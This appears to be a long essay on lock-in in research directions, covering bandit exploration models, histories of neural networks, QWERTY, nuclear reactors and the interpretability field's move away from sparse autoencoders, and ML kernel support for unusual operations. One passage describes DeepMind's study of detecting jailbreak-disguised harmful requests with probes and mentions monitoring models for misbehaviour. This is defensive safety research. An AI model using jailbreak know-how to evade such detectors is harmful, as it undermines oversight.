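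A funder may care less about results along the way than about having the right direction at the end. Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues study this problem in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2024), where the aim is to identify the arm that would have the highest payoff after receiving the whole budget. They tested two algorithms on five noisy arms, with one arm best for budgets up to 185 pulls and another best for larger budgets. The optimistic algorithm, which projects each arm's growth to the end of the budget, consistently picked the right arm once the budget was a little above 185 pulls. The other algorithm, which drops the arm with the lowest recent average in each phase, needed more than 1,000 pulls to get its error rate below 5%. However, the optimistic algorithm used so many pulls on other arms that its chosen arm was still underdeveloped, while the arm the second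 algorithm recommended was closer to its full payoff.

### When gains do not diminish

Suppose arm 2 pays nothing for 50 pulls and 1 per pull after that. Always pulling it earns 50 over 100 rounds, which beats arm 1. But after two pulls, its latest payoff and latest gain are both zero, so the optimistic estimate is zero however many rounds remain. Heidari and colleagues' algorithm then drops arm 2 and earns 10.8 less than it would have by always pulling it. R-ed-UCB never goes back to arm 2 either. Both methods treat the estimate as an upper limit on the arm's future payoffs, but it isn't one when payoffs jump at a threshold.

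Blum and Ravichandran use a similar case to explain why they assume diminishing gains. One arm yields nothing for half the game and 1 afterwards, while all the others yield nothing forever, so the gambler cannot tell them apart until it is too late. Forced exploration can get past a threshold, but someone has to choose the number of forced pulls beforehand. For the arm whose rewards start after 50 pulls, σ is 84. The gambler cannot tell from a run of zeros whether the next pull will cross a threshold, so a funder needs other evidence, such as a theoretical argument or progress on an intermediate measure.

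Growth that speeds up causes a milder version of the problem. If an arm pays (*n*/100)² on its *n*th pull, a projection from the first 20 pulls puts its hundredth payoff at about 0.35, but the actual payoff will be 1. A research direction could follow such a curve while its shared tools are improving. Neural networks did poorly for decades before suitable data and chips arrived, and may have had a threshold of this kind.

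Restless arms are easier to handle. Metelli and colleagues note that, even without diminishing gains, some methods achieve shrinking average losses on them, as long as the payoffs do not change too often or by too much in total. The gambler loses little by continuing to check an arm while others develop it. Every few years, a laboratory can likewise rerun a method it has neglected, provided that someone else is working on it.

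There is some evidence that gains diminish on small scales. Heidari and colleagues cite laboratory studies of human learning that find this pattern. In machine learning, Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, ran 200 steps of automatic tuning on each of several types of model, with 32 repetitions, on datasets from four benchmarks. Once a model had reached a certain level, further tuning often brought only small gains. On one benchmark the spread of results changed significantly over time, but the ranking of the best types of model stayed much the same. These were finished methods with working software, however, and tuning them is only the last stage of developing a direction. The study provides little evidence about how a method improves over the years in which people build its tools.

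### How much to spend on exploration

The bandit problems so far have mostly scored the gambler on total payoff, whereas research often benefits most from its single best result. Exploration sacrifices less when only the best payoff counts. With two arms and 100 pulls, the gambler can pull arm 1 once for 0.4 and use the other 99 pulls on arm 2. If arm 2 keeps improving, its payoff reaches 0.99, and if it does not, the gambler still has the 0.4. Choosing becomes hard again when there are many arms, because there are not enough pulls to develop them all.

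Mussi and colleagues prove that below a minimum budget, no algorithm can be sure of beating a random guess on every problem. If the *n*th gain shrinks like 1/*n*^β, with β above 1, each inferior arm adds (1/8Δ)^(1/(β−1)) pulls to this minimum, where Δ is how far its final payoff falls short of the best. With 65 arms, a β of 1.5 and gaps of 0.01, the minimum is 10,000 pulls, or about 156 for each inferior arm, and halving the gaps quadruples it. The minimum rises steeply when gains fade more slowly, because a trailing arm has more room to catch up. With the same gaps and a β of 1.25, each inferior arm would add over 24,000 pulls.

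From the lower bound for Thompson sampling, Fiandri and colleagues conclude that a method with no other information must pull every arm a number of times proportional to σ, since any arm might be the slow starter. An exploration budget therefore has to grow with both the number of directions and the time a good one might take to show its quality. If ten small grants all end before then, funders may learn nothing about which direction is best.

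When there isn't enough money to develop every direction, it is better to develop a few of them properly. Blum and Ravichandran consider *k* arms whose payoffs all rise along the same line, until all but one level off after *T*/√*k* pulls. With 100 arms and 10,000 rounds, the other 99 level off after 1,000 pulls. The gambler can pull at most ten arms 1,000 times each, and so has about a one in ten chance of finding the one that keeps rising. In general, no method can guarantee more than 3/√*k* of the best possible total payoff, which is 30% with 100 arms.

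Their algorithm comes within a constant factor of this limit if it is given a rough estimate of the best arm's final payoff. It picks an arm at random and draws a straight line from zero to that final payoff. It pulls the arm until the arm's payoff falls below the line, then abandons it for good and picks another at random. When gains diminish, the best arm never falls below the line. Without an estimate of the final payoff, the algorithm spends half the game making one, and the guarantee worsens by a factor of about log *k*.

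The random order is important. If a method tries arms in a fixed order, the good arm may be last, so the method can guarantee only about 1/*k* of the best total. A funder who always starts with whatever most resembles the current leader is also following a fixed order, though research directions are not deliberately arranged to make that order fail.

Better guarantees are possible when good arms show promise early. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) assumes that after any fraction *x* of the game, an arm pays at least *x*^β of its final payoff. Under this assumption, the loss factor falls from about √*k* to about *k*^(β/(1+β)). If β is 1/2, an arm reaches at least half its final payoff within a quarter of the game, and the loss factor with 100 arms falls from about 10 to about 4.6. The paper also shows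 how to learn from similar past problems when to abandon an arm. This requires complete payoff curves, including those of arms that turned out badly. The history of research has few complete curves, because people abandon directions before their full payoff is known. A rule that learned only from the directions they kept would underestimate slow starters.

Even a sound exploration plan may fail if no individual has a reason to carry it out. Suppose five researchers take turns in the original two-arm example, with 20 rounds each. Each can earn 8 on arm 1. If they all work on arm 2, they earn 2.1, 6.1, 10.1, 14.1 and 18.1, a total of 50.5 instead of 40. But the first researcher would have to give up 5.9 to benefit the others, so she chooses arm 1, and everyone after her does the same, as in Arthur's table of payoffs.

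*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) models a related problem that philosophers call a pessimism trap, in which people settle for less ambitious goals because of what their predecessors did, and designs subsidies to help communities escape it. In the two-arm example, a funder could pay the first researcher 5.9 and the second 1.9, after which arm 2 has a higher payoff than arm 1 without a subsidy. The total subsidy of 7.8 produces a gain of 10.5. If arm 2's payoff stops rising at 0.2, the funder finds out on the second researcher's first project, after spending about 6.

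## Case histories of directions that won, waited or were dropped

Neural networks trailed symbolic AI for decades before overtaking it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes much of the delay to the computers and programming languages of the time. Economists have told similar stories about typewriter keyboards and nuclear reactors, though the keyboard story has drawn a detailed rebuttal.

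### Why neural networks waited

Most of the ideas behind deep learning were old by the time it succeeded. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. This training procedure works backwards from a network's error to find how much each parameter contributed to it. Fukushima and Miyake described a deep convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, in 1982, and Yann LeCun's group trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Most researchers did not accept deep networks as promising until about three decades after these ideas appeared.

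CPUs, the standard processors of the period, work through varied instructions one after another and fetch data from memory through a single channel. Neural networks need large matrix multiplications, so CPUs running them spent much of their time waiting for data. *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a collection edited by Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson, already called for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s. Chip makers had little reason to build them because general-purpose processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, and a specialised design could be out of date soon after it went on sale.

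Symbolic AI suited the available hardware and programming languages better than neural networks did. Its programs consisted largely of logical conditions, which ran well on CPUs and were easy to write in Lisp and Prolog, the languages AI students had to learn until the mid-1990s. People usually wrote neural networks in lower-level languages such as C++. Matlab had a neural-network toolbox from 1992, but dedicated libraries such as Torch arrived only around 2002.

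A few companies and laboratories built parallel computers. Hooker writes that most of these machines favoured logic programming, and she names the Connection Machine of 1985 and Japan's Fifth Generation project. She also lists the Ring Array Processor, which doesn't belong there because Nelson Morgan's group in Berkeley built it to train neural networks for speech recognition. So hardware for neural networks existed, but every new version needed custom silicon and there was no mass market to pay for it.

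Video games provided that market. Gamers paid for the development of GPUs, and in the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on them. Hooker illustrates the difference with a Google system from 2012 that used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats, and a system described in a 2013 paper that did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Adam Coates and colleagues, who wrote the 2013 paper, actually describe three machines with four GPUs each for a network of that size, but twelve GPUs is still far less hardware than 16,000 CPU cores.

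Both of those systems were neural networks, so the comparison measures how much the right chip helped one direction. It doesn't show how symbolic AI would have done with hardware designed for it. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The same difficulty applies to her more recent example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs badly on GPUs.

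### Data, mathematics and raw speed

In his lectures, Hinton has given a broader explanation of the delay. He says the labelled datasets of the 1980s were thousands of times too small and the computers were millions of times too slow. He also says researchers began training from badly chosen parameter values and used the wrong mathematical function inside each unit of the network. Of these problems, only computer speed concerns hardware, and much of the shortfall in speed would have existed whichever kind of chip the industry had favoured.

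By 2012 researchers had made progress on all four problems. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained their network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two GPUs for five to six days. They replaced each unit's usual S-shaped function with one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. In a test on a smaller network, this change alone made training to a given error rate six times faster. Since the data, the chips and the better mathematics all arrived within a few years of each other, it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to the lack of any one of them.

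Neural networks had already succeeded in the 1990s on problems that needed less data and computing power. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that a commercial system built around convolutional networks was reading several million bank cheques a day. The system ran without GPUs. The computers of the time limited which problems neural networks could solve, but they did not rule out the whole research direction.

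Machine translation later went through a comparable change. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recall a 2005 talk by Franz Och of Google. His statistical system chose translations by counting how often phrases occurred in existing texts. Och showed its accuracy rising as he added training text, up to more than a trillion words on more than a thousand processor cores. Each equal gain in accuracy required doubling the text. Most language pairs had far too little, so researchers assembled what they could from parliamentary records, Bible translations and the web.

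Software mattered as well. For several years, large commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English, but in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly. Saphra and colleagues attribute the win to KenLM, an efficient library for the language models used at the time.

Soon afterwards neural systems displaced the whole statistical approach, even though that approach had its own datasets, libraries and scoring rule. As early as 2005, two researchers had warned that the scoring rule, BLEU, might favour phrase-based systems because it also works by matching phrases. One likely reason the statistical approach still lost its lead is that the parallel texts, which had taken years to collect, could train a neural system just as well, so researchers did not have to collect new ones.

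### QWERTY and the price of retraining

Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In his account, Christopher Sholes and his partners arrived at the layout by trial and error around 1870, partly to stop the metal typebars from colliding. Machines without typebars soon appeared. The home row of one rival layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. But touch typing spread from the late 1880s, and typists had learned it on QWERTY. Employers therefore bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Changing a machine was cheaper than retraining a person, so rival manufacturers began to offer QWERTY too.

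August Dvorak patented a new keyboard layout in 1936 that put the most common letters in the home row. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If that figure is right, offices around the world have wasted money for decades by not switching.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard. Dvorak himself was the navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war, and the navy's report calculated the progress of its two groups of typists in different ways. The paper gave more weight to a trial that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout, and they took more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. He then gave ten QWERTY typists extra practice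 too, and they improved faster than the Dvorak group. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias in turn, but he gave both groups extra training, which helped avoid crediting the keyboard with the effect of practice.

The ten-day figure is also hard to reconcile with how offices worked, because a company with a large typing pool could have retrained its own staff and kept the entire benefit without waiting for others to switch.

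In their later work on path dependence, Liebowitz and Margolis named the distinctions they also applied to video formats. The keyboard could fall into any of these categories, depending on the facts.

| Path dependence | When QWERTY would qualify |
|---|---|
| First-degree | The two layouts are about equally good |
| Second-degree | Dvorak's layout is better, but nobody could have known that when QWERTY spread, and the gain is too small to justify retraining now |
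| Third-degree | Retraining pays for itself in ten days and employers still don't do it |

David's figure would make QWERTY a third-degree case. Strong's results point to the first or second degree, as do simulations by Donald Norman and David Rumelhart, which gave Dvorak's layout an advantage of only about 5%. Everyone in this dispute accepts that QWERTY prevailed because of its history, but they disagree about whether this did much harm.

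### A reactor for submarines

In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Robin Cowan described a case in which the military was the early adopter. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons enough to keep the chain reaction going. Canada developed a design that uses heavy water, while Britain and France began with gas-cooled graphite reactors.

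The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines in the early 1950s. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the navy's design was the furthest advanced. The Shippingport station, which opened in 1957, used a reactor originally designed for an aircraft carrier. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them. Each plant gave builders and operators more experience, which made the next order less risky for the customer. Cowan argues that light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the market. France abandoned gas-graphite reactors for light water in 1969.

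Cowan writes that light-water reactors are generally considered inferior to other designs. But engineers never gained comparable experience with the other designs, and the record of those designs is mixed. Canada's heavy-water reactors worked well. Britain persisted with gas cooling, and its Dungeness B station, begun in 1965, produced no electricity until 1983. If Britain had built a hundred such stations, its engineers might have learned to build them quickly, or the stations might all have been expensive mistakes.

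Light-water reactors owe a great deal to the navy, which wanted a reactor that would fit in a submarine, and neural networks owe a great deal to gamers, who bought GPUs for better graphics. Hooker sees the GPU as a lucky accident that finally let a good idea succeed, while Cowan sees the submarine as an accident that let a worse design win. The two histories are similar, but neither is enough to judge how good the winner was.

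### Is all of science in a local optimum?

Mabrok thinks that accidents of this kind have shaped most of science. He compares scientific progress to an optimisation method that always takes the step with the greatest immediate improvement, like a walker who keeps going downhill and ends up in the nearest valley, although there may be a deeper one beyond the ridge. Height stands for what he calls explanatory cost, which combines the phenomena a framework cannot predict, the difficulty of computing its predictions, and how much it obscures the structure of nature. He claims that small changes to today's frameworks would no longer reduce this cost much, but that some very different framework would.

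He gives no units for explanatory cost and no rule for weighing its parts, so nobody can calculate whether a rival would score better. The argument depends on his examples, such as geometric algebra, an alternative to the vectors that physics students learn.

A vector is a quantity with a size and a direction, and the usual system has two ways to multiply a pair of them. The dot product gives a number. The cross product gives a third vector at right angles to both, which makes sense in three dimensions but not in two or four. In 1878 William Clifford, building on work by Grassmann and Hamilton, put forward a single product:

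ab = a·b + a∧b

The first term is the ordinary dot product. The second is a flat patch with an area and a direction of rotation, and it works in any number of dimensions. Clifford died young, and Josiah Willard Gibbs's simpler vector calculus became the standard in teaching. David Hestenes took up Clifford's algebra again in the 1960s. In this language, and with suitable units, Maxwell's four equations for electricity and magnetism become one:

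∇F = J

Here F combines the electric and magnetic fields, J combines charge and current, and ∇ stands for the rates of change in space and time.

The single equation is elegant, but it makes no new predictions, since it separates into the original four. Mabrok's general reply to such objections is that two formalisms can agree on every prediction and still differ in how well they extend to new problems, as Lagrangian mechanics extends to field theory and general relativity more naturally than Newton's version does. But physicists did learn Lagrangian mechanics, and they now use both. Apparently they will make the effort to learn a new formalism when the benefit is large enough. They also adopted parts of Clifford's algebra where they needed them. The matrices in Dirac's equation for the electron, for example, follow its rules.

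Mabrok sees geometric algebra's marginal place in physics teaching as a sign of institutional lock-in. But it would be just as marginal if its advantage over Gibbs's vectors were real but small for most purposes. One way to test this would be to teach both systems to similar students for the same number of hours and then give them the same problems.

His example from statistics is more persuasive. Significance tests spread partly because researchers could carry them out before computers existed. The main alternative, Bayesian inference, calculates how probable a hypothesis is given the data, which used to take far too much computation. Computers have removed that obstacle, but textbooks still teach significance tests and reviewers still expect them. A researcher who switches alone may have trouble publishing, so a practice can continue after the reason for adopting it is gone. It is much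 less clear how many false findings Bayesian methods would have prevented if the same researchers had used them under the same pressure to publish.

In all of Mabrok's examples, he believes the neglected option was better. Saphra and colleagues mention a direction that had less to show for itself. In the years of statistical translation, many researchers tried to improve their systems by adding grammar and meaning. The academic work on syntax and semantics produced no lasting inventions, and Google's statistical system was still a lookup table of phrases at the end of its life. People rarely write histories of failures like this. If 100 directions lose out, five of them deserved better, and historians write only about those five, every published case will seem to show that neglected ideas have hidden merit.

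### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, recently built many shared tools for one method, and some laboratories then moved on from it. This can serve as a test of lock-in, though none of the researchers presented it as one.

While a language model processes text, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list often seems to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activation x as a sum of entries from a large dictionary, which it learns during training:

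x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern of numbers that may correspond to a concept, and each f is the strength of that pattern. Training pushes the sum to match the activation while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, so a person can try to label the few remaining patterns.

Shared tools for this work appeared quickly. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues reported that producing it took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. The SAELens library helped people train their own SAEs, and the website Neuronpedia let anyone browse the learned patterns. SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), compared SAEs on eight measures. In May 2024, before most of these tools existed, *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* argued that attractive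 examples had not shown SAEs to be competitive at finding and fixing faults in models.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the DeepMind team that had worked on Gemma Scope, published a negative result less than a year after its release. They wanted to detect users with harmful intentions, including those who disguise their requests with tricks called jailbreaks. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, which contained unfamiliar jailbreaks. SAEs should have had an advantage, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts ought to be less easily misled by accidental features of its training examples.

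The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives a weight to every number in the activation. It was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector with a single SAE pattern could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 patterns it fitted them well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when the team applied them to an SAE's reconstruction of the activation, so the SAE was losing relevant information. The SAE did help the team notice formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which they then removed. Removing them probably helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on those differences.

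Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority and speculated that the field was "over-invested in them". Other groups had reached similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that "we really wanted SAEs to win", but that apparent gains disappeared whenever the team tried hard to find a strong rival method. SAEs could also score well on the usual training measures without finding most of the true features. In an artificial test with known features, reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four leading designs explained around 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

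Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to DeepMind's reading of its experiment. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better detectors, so the experiment mostly tested whether detectors benefit from using few concepts. He preferred to test SAEs on problems that lack the labelled examples a linear probe requires. Neel Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, answered that the experiment was only one of his reasons. Several other practical tests had failed, flaws in SAEs kept turning up, and most of the successes seemed contrived. He thought good uses should have been easier to find if SAEs were a great advance.

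DeepMind then retreated further. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that the team was disappointed with attempts to reverse-engineer whole models and would now try the simplest methods first. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term programme of breaking models down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey mainly cites urgent needs, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring models that reason without writing their thoughts down, so the change is weaker evidence about the merit of SAEs than DeepMind's results are. Some people at Anthropic still use SAEs, and researchers from its fellowship programme call them "a valuable tool" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*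 (2026).

Millions of learned patterns, free software and a benchmark did not keep these teams committed to SAEs, but leaving was easy. A linear probe uses the same activations, runs on the same chips and takes far less computation to train than an SAE. Leaving would have been much harder if the alternatives had needed new chips. DeepMind could also change its priorities without waiting for any other laboratory, and researchers could apply their skills to other methods. Subhash Kantamneni, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, went on to work on a tool in which one model describes an activation in English and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) came with code and trained models, so researchers have begun building shared tools again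 around a new method.

Some researchers now think the field took up SAEs for a bad reason. The older approach was to study individual neurons, the units whose outputs help make up a model's activations. In 2023, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by their most generous measure. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the early evidence, partly because their tools were weak. His preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neurons in a recent model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" have all changed since 2023, and Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers stopped focusing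 on individual neurons because of a poor early score that better tools would have raised.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote, also finds that neurons respond selectively and that short descriptions can capture what they do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on practical safety tasks. Without any extra training, neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search. Classifiers trained on labelled examples, the kind of simple tool that had beaten SAEs at DeepMind, usually beat the neurons too.

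## Machine learning frameworks and the cost of non-standard operations

Interpretability teams could switch easily from sparse autoencoders to linear probes because both ran on the same software and chips. A method that needs unusual arithmetic is harder to adopt. It may run many times slower than an established method even if it needs no more calculations, so its developers wait longer for each result and can do fewer experiments.

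### From Python to a kernel

Researchers usually describe a model in Python as a series of operations on tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. In PyTorch's default mode, each operation starts a ready-made kernel on the GPU. The kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory, does the arithmetic and writes the result back. The next kernel then reads that result from memory. Moving the data often takes longer than the arithmetic.

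PyTorch also has an optional compiler, torch.compile, which can remove some of this traffic. *Flashlight* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on extending the compiler, describes how it works. One component, TorchDynamo, records the program's operations as a graph. Another, TorchInductor, rewrites most of them as loops over the numbers in a tensor and joins neighbouring loops, which is called fusion. For example, an addition followed by a square root can become one kernel that reads its data once. TorchInductor then writes the kernel in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. On more than 180 existing models, the compiler made trained models run 2.27 times as fast on average, and made training 1.41 times as fast.

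Some operations skip the rest of this process. For matrix multiplication, TorchInductor fills in a template that experts wrote or calls a library that specialists tuned for the chip. It also searches the graph for the standard form of attention, the operation with which a transformer relates the parts of a text to one another, and replaces it with a hand-optimised kernel. These heavily optimised routes, called fast paths, are open only to standard operations. A researcher who changes one line of the attention formula may break the pattern and lose the fast kernel. On the fast path for matrix multiplication, however, TorchInductor can fuse only simple steps with the multiplication, so a more complicated step before or after it has to pass its data through main memory.

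### Why capsule networks ran slowly

Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, described what happens to an operation that has no fast implementation, a problem they had met in their own research on capsule networks. A capsule outputs a short list or small grid of numbers, which might describe the position and angle of part of an object, whereas a unit in an ordinary convolutional network outputs a single number. A procedure called routing then sets how strongly each capsule influences the capsules in the next layer.

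A convolution over capsules has several more dimensions than an ordinary one, and existing convolution kernels did not support them. CPUs could run it reasonably efficiently, but nearly all machine-learning research used accelerators. Barham and Isard tried compilers that generate a new kernel for whatever operation the user describes. They tested these on an ordinary two-dimensional convolution, and after an hour's search the generated code was still about eight times slower than it could have been.

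That test used a standard operation, so it separates the effect of tuning from the effect of an unusual design. A new operation that was equally efficient in principle might have looked eight times worse than convolution only because nobody had tuned it by hand.

One of the compilers, Tensor Comprehensions, did find a kernel that beat a hand-tuned one in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for GPUs, after searching for about 17 minutes. But a model may contain many kernels, and a researcher who keeps changing the design may have to repeat the search after each change.

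The easiest and fastest solution was to build the capsule operation out of standard operations that PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow already had. This meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation needed. Whole programs had a similar problem. A ready-made kernel requires its data to be in a particular order in memory, so the frameworks used a fixed order for the most computationally demanding operations and added steps elsewhere to rearrange the data.

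Barham and Isard also argued that programming languages and compilers were holding each other back, and gave named dimensions as an example. Programmers normally have to remember that dimension 0 of a tensor is, say, the image and dimension 3 is the colour. Names would be clearer, and the program would no longer depend on the order of the dimensions. But existing kernels require a fixed order, which makes named dimensions awkward to add to a language. Back-end developers, who write the part of a compiler that produces code for a particular chip, have little reason to support a feature that no popular language uses.

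### Moving ordinary functions to another chip

Even common functions can slow down on a different chip. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested about 65 functions each from PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, a newer framework from Google. They took each framework's most common functions in a large collection of public Python code, plus a random sample from every level of popularity, and ran the framework's own tests for them on a GPU and a TPU. In the table, a function fails if any of its tests fails.

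| Framework | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU | Ran slower on the TPU, where timing was possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Of the 43 PyTorch functions that could be timed on both a GPU and a TPU, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU.

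The TPU hardware cannot be the main reason, since the same chip ran nearly all the JAX functions, usually faster than the GPU did. Google designed JAX around XLA, the compiler that produces code for TPUs. PyTorch's developers started with GPUs and added XLA support later, in a separate library.

Mince and colleagues found no sign that engineers look after the most popular functions first. PyTorch's 20 most-used functions failed on the TPU slightly more often than its functions overall, at 46% against 44%. On the GPU, 33% of TensorFlow's top 20 failed, against 22% of its functions overall. Failure rates depended most on whether someone had invested in that particular combination of framework and chip.

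The slowdowns probably exaggerate what a typical user would experience. The tests were tiny programs, so moving data to the TPU or recompiling a kernel took up much of the total time. In a training run that lasts for days, some of these delays would make up a smaller share. Some failures were also minor. About a fifth of the PyTorch and TensorFlow failures on the TPU happened because its number format is less precise than the tests required. The missing functions are more serious for research, because a single one can stop an entire program.

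The PyTorch figures are probably out of date now. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes new Google software that should let developers move an existing PyTorch program to a TPU by changing the name of the device. The older library worked only if every chip ran identical code, so developers had to remove small differences, such as one process doing extra work to keep a log. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) presents the open-source version as a collaboration between Google and Meta. Amazon opened a public test of similar software for its Trainium chips at the same time, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026).

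Some models will still need changes to run at full speed. Basile and colleagues often see models whose attention uses vectors of 64 numbers, while current TPUs are most efficient with 128 or 256. Google had a strong commercial reason to make its chips work with PyTorch, but an obscure research method rarely has a sponsor with that kind of incentive.

### How one form of attention became fast

Attention shows how much a single kernel can influence which ideas researchers try. For every token in a text, meaning a word or part of a word, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. With these lists stacked into grids Q, K and V, the standard formula is

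softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, and d is the length of each query. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for a token is the weighted average of the values. A text of 16,384 tokens has 268 million scores. A simple implementation writes all of them to the GPU's main memory and reads them back, repeating this for each of the many copies of the operation that a model runs in parallel.

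FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, does the whole calculation in one kernel. It works through the scores in small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory and never stores the full table. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the entire row. For numerical safety, programs subtract the largest score in the row from every score x, take the exponentials and divide by their sum. But when FlashAttention processes a block, it has not yet seen the later scores. It therefore keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and corrects the sum whenever a larger score appears:

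new sum = old sum × e^(old maximum − new maximum) + e^(x − new maximum)

Suppose the first two scores are 1 and 3. After the first, the maximum is 1 and the sum is 1. After the second, the maximum is 3 and the sum is e⁻² + 1, or about 1.14, the same as if the program had used 3 as the maximum from the start. According to Bozhi You and colleagues, the compilers in common use cannot find this rearrangement automatically, so a person had to program it.

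FlashAttention's speed was available only for the forms of attention that its programmers had included. Researchers have proposed many others. ALiBi lowers the score of distant tokens so that a model trained on short texts can handle longer ones. Sliding-window attention ignores all but nearby tokens, and soft-capping stops scores from becoming too large. Researchers also want to combine these, and each combination may need its own kernel. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2024) call the result a "software lottery" in *Flex Attention*. For example, FlashAttention-2 supported ALiBi, but the early release of FlashAttention-3 that they tested did not, so ALiBi users could not benefit from the newer kernel.

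In at least one case, missing kernels seem to have changed the design of a company's models. PyTorch's 2024 blog post *FlexAttention* reports that the AI company MosaicML gave "lack of kernel support" as its main reason for replacing ALiBi with rotary embeddings, another way to represent token positions. The report is second-hand and comes from developers who were presenting a solution to this problem. But it is more direct evidence than a benchmark showing that an operation is slow, because the company named software as the reason for its choice.

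### FlexAttention and its limits

FlexAttention, the solution in that post, lets a researcher write a short Python function that changes the attention scores:

softmax(f(QKᵀ/√d)) V

The researcher supplies f, and PyTorch's compiler inserts it into a kernel template that experts wrote by hand. For sliding windows and similar patterns, a second function marks which pairs of tokens to ignore. The software divides the table of scores into blocks, normally 128 by 128, and skips any block in which every pair is marked.

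Dong and colleagues compared FlexAttention with existing kernels on seven variants of attention. It ran at between 0.68 and 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention-2 on variants that FlashAttention-2 already supported. On unsupported variants, it was 5.49 to 8.00 times faster than PyTorch's usual fallback. For one combination of ALiBi with a memory-saving form of attention, FlashAttention's kernel for generating text had a fallback that ran at a fifth of the best speed. FlexAttention sped up complete models by less, making training up to about 2.4 times as fast and text generation up to about twice as fast.

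FlexAttention also saved programming time. The PyTorch team mentions a researcher who would otherwise have spent over a week writing a kernel. More than a thousand code repositories now use FlexAttention, according to PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*. This suggests slow kernels had discouraged people, although some of those projects would have gone ahead without it.

Some variants still don't fit the template, including differential attention, which subtracts one attention result from another, and several kinds of attention in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Bozhi You and colleagues extended PyTorch's compiler so that it can produce FlashAttention-style kernels, including the running correction to the softmax sum, from ordinary Python code. Their compiler made one of AlphaFold's attention operations at least five times faster.

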